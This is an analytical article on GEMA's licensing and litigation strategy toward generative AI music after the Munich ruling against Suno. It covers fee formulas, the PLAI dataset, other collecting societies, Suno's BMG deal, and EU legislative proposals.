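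Whether storing a song in a model counts as a use also matters to other collecting societies, because most developers train their models abroad. SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary*, the Swiss society's note on the OpenAI case, suggests that foreign training would be less of a problem if higher courts confirmed that storage is a use. A society could then demand payment where the company offers the model.

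### The licence for generative AI

GEMA presented its licence on 19 September 2024 at the Reeperbahn Festival, a music industry event in Hamburg. According to GEMA's *AI and music*, a one-off payment for training data would not be nearly enough, given what developers could earn from the results, so GEMA wants a continuing share.

GEMA's *Two components* describes the two parts of the licence. One is for companies that offer generative AI services in Germany, wherever they train their models. It covers pre-training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and the generation of music. The company pays 30% of its net income from the service or, if it earns little or nothing, a minimum fee linked to the amount of output.

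"Net income" usually means profit, but GEMA's explanation refers to subscription fees and other revenues, so the term probably means revenue after sales tax. If a generator took in €10 million from German users and had €8 million in other costs, a 30% share would be €600,000 if based on profit and €3 million if based on revenue. The €3 million fee would turn its €2 million profit into a €1 million loss.

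If R is revenue, N the number of songs generated and m the minimum fee per song, the company pays whichever is higher:

fee = max(0.3 × R, m × N).

GEMA's description gives no figure for m. The table assumes one cent.

| Invented example | Subscription service | Free service |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €10 million | €200,000 |
| Songs generated | 50 million | 50 million |
| 30% of revenue | €3 million | €60,000 |
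| Minimum fee | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| Amount due | €3 million | €500,000 |

The minimum prevents a company from using the songs almost for free while it builds a customer base. It could also make a free service impossible to run, as in the example, where the fee is more than twice the revenue.

GEMA justifies its 30% rate by calling generative AI one of the most intensive uses of music. But that is about twice the share that songwriters and publishers typically get from streaming, where more than half of the revenue goes to the recording side. If record labels insisted on the same ratio for AI, the combined shares would exceed the generator's entire revenue. The labels would have to accept less than they do in streaming, or GEMA would have to lower its rate.

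The 30% rate may no longer be current. GEMA still offered the two-part licence in July 2026, but its overview of the offer does not include a percentage.

The other part of the licence covers later uses of a generated song, such as a shop playing it as background music or a streaming platform carrying it. GEMA wants composers to receive at least as much from these uses as they would for a song written by people. If a café pays GEMA €500 a year for ordinary music, it would therefore save nothing on those fees by switching to generated songs.

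This part protects far more money than Suno alone could pay. If Suno earned $12 million a year in Germany, a 30% share would be $3.6 million, or less than 0.3% of GEMA's income. In 2025, GEMA earned €319 million from streaming and €185 million from recorded music played in public, according to the agenda for its annual members' meeting, *Tagesordnung für die Versammlung der ordentlichen Mitglieder* (2026). Generated music could replace some of the music that earns this income.

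It is also the part with the weakest legal basis. GEMA says that generated music contains protectable elements of the songs used for training. The Munich court found such elements in six outputs that GEMA had selected. Under current law, a café owes the composers nothing for playing a generated song that has no recognisable element of anyone's work.

GEMA's general counsel, Kai Welp, has proposed shifting the burden of proof by extending the "GEMA presumption" to generated music. German courts presume that popular music played in public is protected and that GEMA represents its authors, so a bar owner who says otherwise has to prove it. Welp made the proposal in *KI-Nutzungen am Beispiel von Audio* (Welp, 2026), a talk he gave three days before the Suno hearing.

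The presumption makes sense because GEMA represents most of the music that bars have traditionally played, but that history is weak evidence about generated music. Deezer, a streaming service, reported that almost 40% of its daily uploads in January 2026 were entirely AI-generated, and by October the share was over half on peak days. In his own slides, Welp cites a February ruling by the Munich Local Court, which he takes to mean that general prompts probably do not make the user an author. Many generated songs may therefore have no author for GEMA to represent.

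### PLAI, a dataset for other kinds of AI

About a week before the Suno ruling, GEMA launched PLAI, a collection of music that companies can license for training. GEMA says it contains about 57,000 works in 178,000 audio files, across more than 60 genres. Much of it is production music, which publishers supply ready-made for films, television and advertising. The files come with information on tempo, key, chords, song structure and mood.

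Unlike GEMA's other licence, PLAI covers the rights in the recordings as well as the compositions, because GEMA assembled it with five music companies, including Sonoton Music and Intervox Production Music. Customers also receive the audio files, so they don't need to rip them from YouTube.

Suno could not have used GEMA's PLAI dataset instead of its own training data. The dataset is far too small to replace the tens of millions of recordings Suno used, and GEMA offers it only for tools whose output does not compete with the music it contains. The first customer was Klangio, a company in Karlsruhe whose software turns recordings into sheet music. GEMA promises contributors "proportionate, appropriate remuneration", but its announcement gives neither a price nor a formula for dividing the money.

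The launch came too late to influence the judgment, but it helped GEMA's public image, because GEMA could present itself as a willing business partner days before the court ruled against a company that had not paid. The launch is weak evidence that a company like Suno could obtain everything it needs, because GEMA keeps such companies out of PLAI.

### The choice of defendants, songs and court

GEMA first sued OpenAI over lyrics, because copying was easier to prove there. In the Suno suit, it applied the same argument to its main business, licensing music that people can play. GEMA's chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, wrote in the society's annual report that the Suno suit put the licensing of audio content "in focus".

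Famous songs suited this plan because judges could recognise them without much help. But six hits are weak evidence about the rest of the repertoire, which GEMA wants to license as a whole. The writers began signing the supplementary AI agreements in September 2024, the same month GEMA presented its licence.

Welp complained in his talk that European developers were at a competitive disadvantage because American companies could copy music in the United States and rely on fair use. He presented section 131 of the Collecting Societies Act as the answer in the Suno case, and the Munich court later based its jurisdiction over the American copying on that rule. A judgment limited to Germany would have left companies free to argue that their training needed no licence.

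GEMA also wanted to influence legislation. In the foreword to the agenda for the May 2026 members' meeting, Holzmüller and the chairman of the supervisory board, Ralf Weigand, wrote that GEMA had already reached an interim goal because its lawsuits were shaping the political debate in Europe. They wrote this almost three months before the Suno ruling.

### GEMA's plans after the ruling

Holzmüller responded to the judgment by saying AI companies must pay for licences. According to GEMA, Welp said recent research suggested that the memorised works were only "the tip of the iceberg". The judgment concerns only six songs, so it does not establish that. Welp also asked European legislators to stop AI companies from moving to countries that do not respect copyright.

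By late November 2026, GEMA did not appear to have brought a new suit against an AI company or agreed a licence with Suno. The political campaign had made more progress. On 20 November, Germany and 14 other EU states asked the European Commission to propose a law on copyright and AI as soon as possible. Holzmüller called this a significant step (Schlinger, 2026, *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung*).

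A week later, the German news agency dpa reported that the German government had suggested to the Commission that companies pay when their systems generate content in the EU that competes with human work. Collecting societies would distribute the money. The justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, had outlined the idea on 9 November and said that payment should not depend on whether a work is recognisable in the output. According to KIberblick's *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (2026), she cited the use of US law in the Suno case to show that a rule limited to training would not go far enough.

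Such a law would free GEMA from having to prove memorisation song by song. But *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) explains that only rightholders who release their works for training free of charge would receive a share. Everyone else would have to negotiate their own licences. GEMA would probably have to give up charging for training to collect for output, whereas its own licence charges for both.

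The proposal resembles what collecting societies had been asking for. GEMA told a Bundestag committee in February that any payment scheme must include output, and a board member of VG Wort, the German collecting society for writers, had outlined a similar right in November 2025. KIberblick found no proof that the government took the idea from them, but pointed out that the societies would benefit because they deduct their costs from the money they distribute. The Commission plans to present a legislative package in the second quarter of 2027, but it is not yet clear whether this will include the German idea.

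### Koda in Denmark and STIM in Sweden

Koda, the Danish society for songwriters, sued Suno in November 2025. Koda cites Aqua's "Barbie Girl", MØ's "Final Song" and Laid Back's "Sunshine Reggae" among its examples. Like GEMA, it accuses Suno of stream-ripping from YouTube. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno sued again* reports that Koda also objects to the scraping of song lyrics. GEMA left lyrics out of its Suno case.

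The Danish court had not decided the case when GEMA won, and the Munich ruling does not bind it. Koda still expects the ruling to carry weight. Jens Skov Thomsen, head of legal affairs at the Danish Artists' Union, was more careful. He told Nielsen, in *Historic ruling against Suno for illegal use of music*, that the judgment does not make all AI training illegal or bring Danish writers immediate compensation. Koda also cannot use section 131 to bring American training before a Danish court, because it is a German rule.

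Koda has the same commercial aim as GEMA. Its press release on the suit cited recent licensing deals as proof that lawful agreements are possible. Koda and the Danish record industry association also published a forecast that AI could reduce Danish music revenue by 28% by 2030. Both organisations have an interest in a high figure, so the forecast is better read as a statement of their fears than as a neutral estimate.

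STIM, the Swedish society, started with a licence instead of a lawsuit. It launched its collective AI licence in September 2025, and the startup Songfox was the first company to take it. The licence combines fees with a share of revenue, and requires software that tries to trace each output to the songs that influenced it. When GEMA launched PLAI ten months later, Welp said that GEMA was the first collecting society to bring an actual AI product to market. STIM had already licensed a customer, so his claim is true only if STIM's licence does not count as a product.

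### Suno's deal with BMG

On 12 August 2026, twelve days after the judgment, Suno announced a worldwide agreement with BMG, the music company owned by the German media group Bertelsmann. The agreement covers recordings and compositions and settles Suno's past use of both. It includes only artists and songwriters who choose to participate, according to Bertelsmann's *BMG and Suno Forge AI Music Alliance* (2026).

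GEMA's victory may have helped bring Suno to an agreement, but the talks probably began before the ruling, since companies rarely negotiate a worldwide agreement in only twelve days. Suno had already licensed music from Warner the previous November, and it needed licensed music for v6. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno shares revenue with its partners but would not disclose the financial terms.

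BMG's agreement with Suno helps GEMA by showing that Suno will pay for compositions, which makes it harder for the company to argue that licensing is impractical. But BMG reached the agreement without GEMA. If large publishers license their catalogues directly, GEMA could be left with the writers whose music AI companies want least. However, a publisher cannot license AI rights that a writer has already given exclusively to GEMA, as most of the writers in the Munich case had.

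Suno said it would retire all its earlier models, including the two in GEMA's suit, when the new ones launched. It trained v6 on licensed Warner music and data from its own users, and drew on technical lessons from the earlier models. GEMA's songs could still have reached v6 through the user data. If those data include tracks that the old models generated, some of the tracks may contain the melody of "Atemlos", and v6 could have learned it.

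### Whether members agreed, and who gets the money

GEMA can license only the rights its members have given it. It collected supplementary AI agreements for the six songs, which suggests that it did not want to rely on its standard contract alone. The standard contract may still be sufficient, but a developer about to pay for the whole repertoire would want to know which writers have granted AI rights.

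GEMA can reply that its members vote on the contract at their annual meeting, but a majority vote is different from the individual choice that BMG offers. The difference matters especially to composers who do not want AI companies to use their music at any price. GEMA has a duty to grant licences, so it could not simply refuse Suno on their behalf. These composers would have to withhold or withdraw their AI rights from GEMA.

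Dividing the income is harder than for radio or streaming, where GEMA can largely base payments on what was played. If the generator in the earlier example used two million works by GEMA's members, about €2.58 million of the €3 million fee would remain after costs of 14.1%. Equal shares would give each work €1.29. If GEMA divided the money by streaming figures instead, a hit with 0.1% of all streams would receive about €2,580, and a song with no streams would receive nothing.

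Equal shares would reward people for registering as many songs as possible, which AI makes easy. Members registered three million new works in 2025, and Welp said that GEMA makes no deduction for machine-generated parts of a song. Paying by streaming figures would avoid this problem, but they measure a song's popularity rather than its value for training. STIM's approach comes closest to paying for actual influence, if the tracing software works. That is hard to verify when an output draws a little on thousands of songs.

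### Small developers and songs that never reappear

A rich company can more easily afford a licence costing 30% of revenue than a startup can. The fees come on top of the cost of lawyers and separate agreements with labels. The German government warned that new copyright rules could make AI models more expensive or less available.

Collective licensing may be better for small companies than private deals. A collecting society has to publish its tariffs and may not discriminate between similar customers, while Suno's terms with BMG and Warner are secret and a newcomer has no right to the same deal. A percentage fee also costs a startup less at first than a large advance payment. The minimum fee is the main danger for small companies, especially those with many free users.

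A developer that considers 30% excessive can ask the arbitration board at the German Patent and Trade Mark Office to review it. Meanwhile, it can get the licence by paying the amount it accepts and either depositing the rest or paying it under reservation. This protects developers from being shut out, but they still have to raise the full amount first, which Suno could do much more easily than a new competitor.

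Most of the songs used for training will probably never reappear in an output, and the text and data mining exception may allow developers to use those without a licence. GEMA can answer that it has reserved its rights, and that the generator's quality depends on the whole collection, not just the hits. The quality argument is a reasonable basis for negotiation, but it does not create a legal claim. The Collecting Societies Act also requires tariffs to take account of how large a part the protected works play in the overall use, which is a reason to charge less for a model that mostly generates new melodies.

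German law already has a payment that does not depend on identifying which songs are copied. Manufacturers and importers of devices such as phones pay a levy because their customers may copy music for private use, and GEMA received €50.6 million from it in 2025. Parliament created this levy, and GEMA's claim to payment for songs that a generator never reproduces would be strongest if legislators created a similar one for AI.
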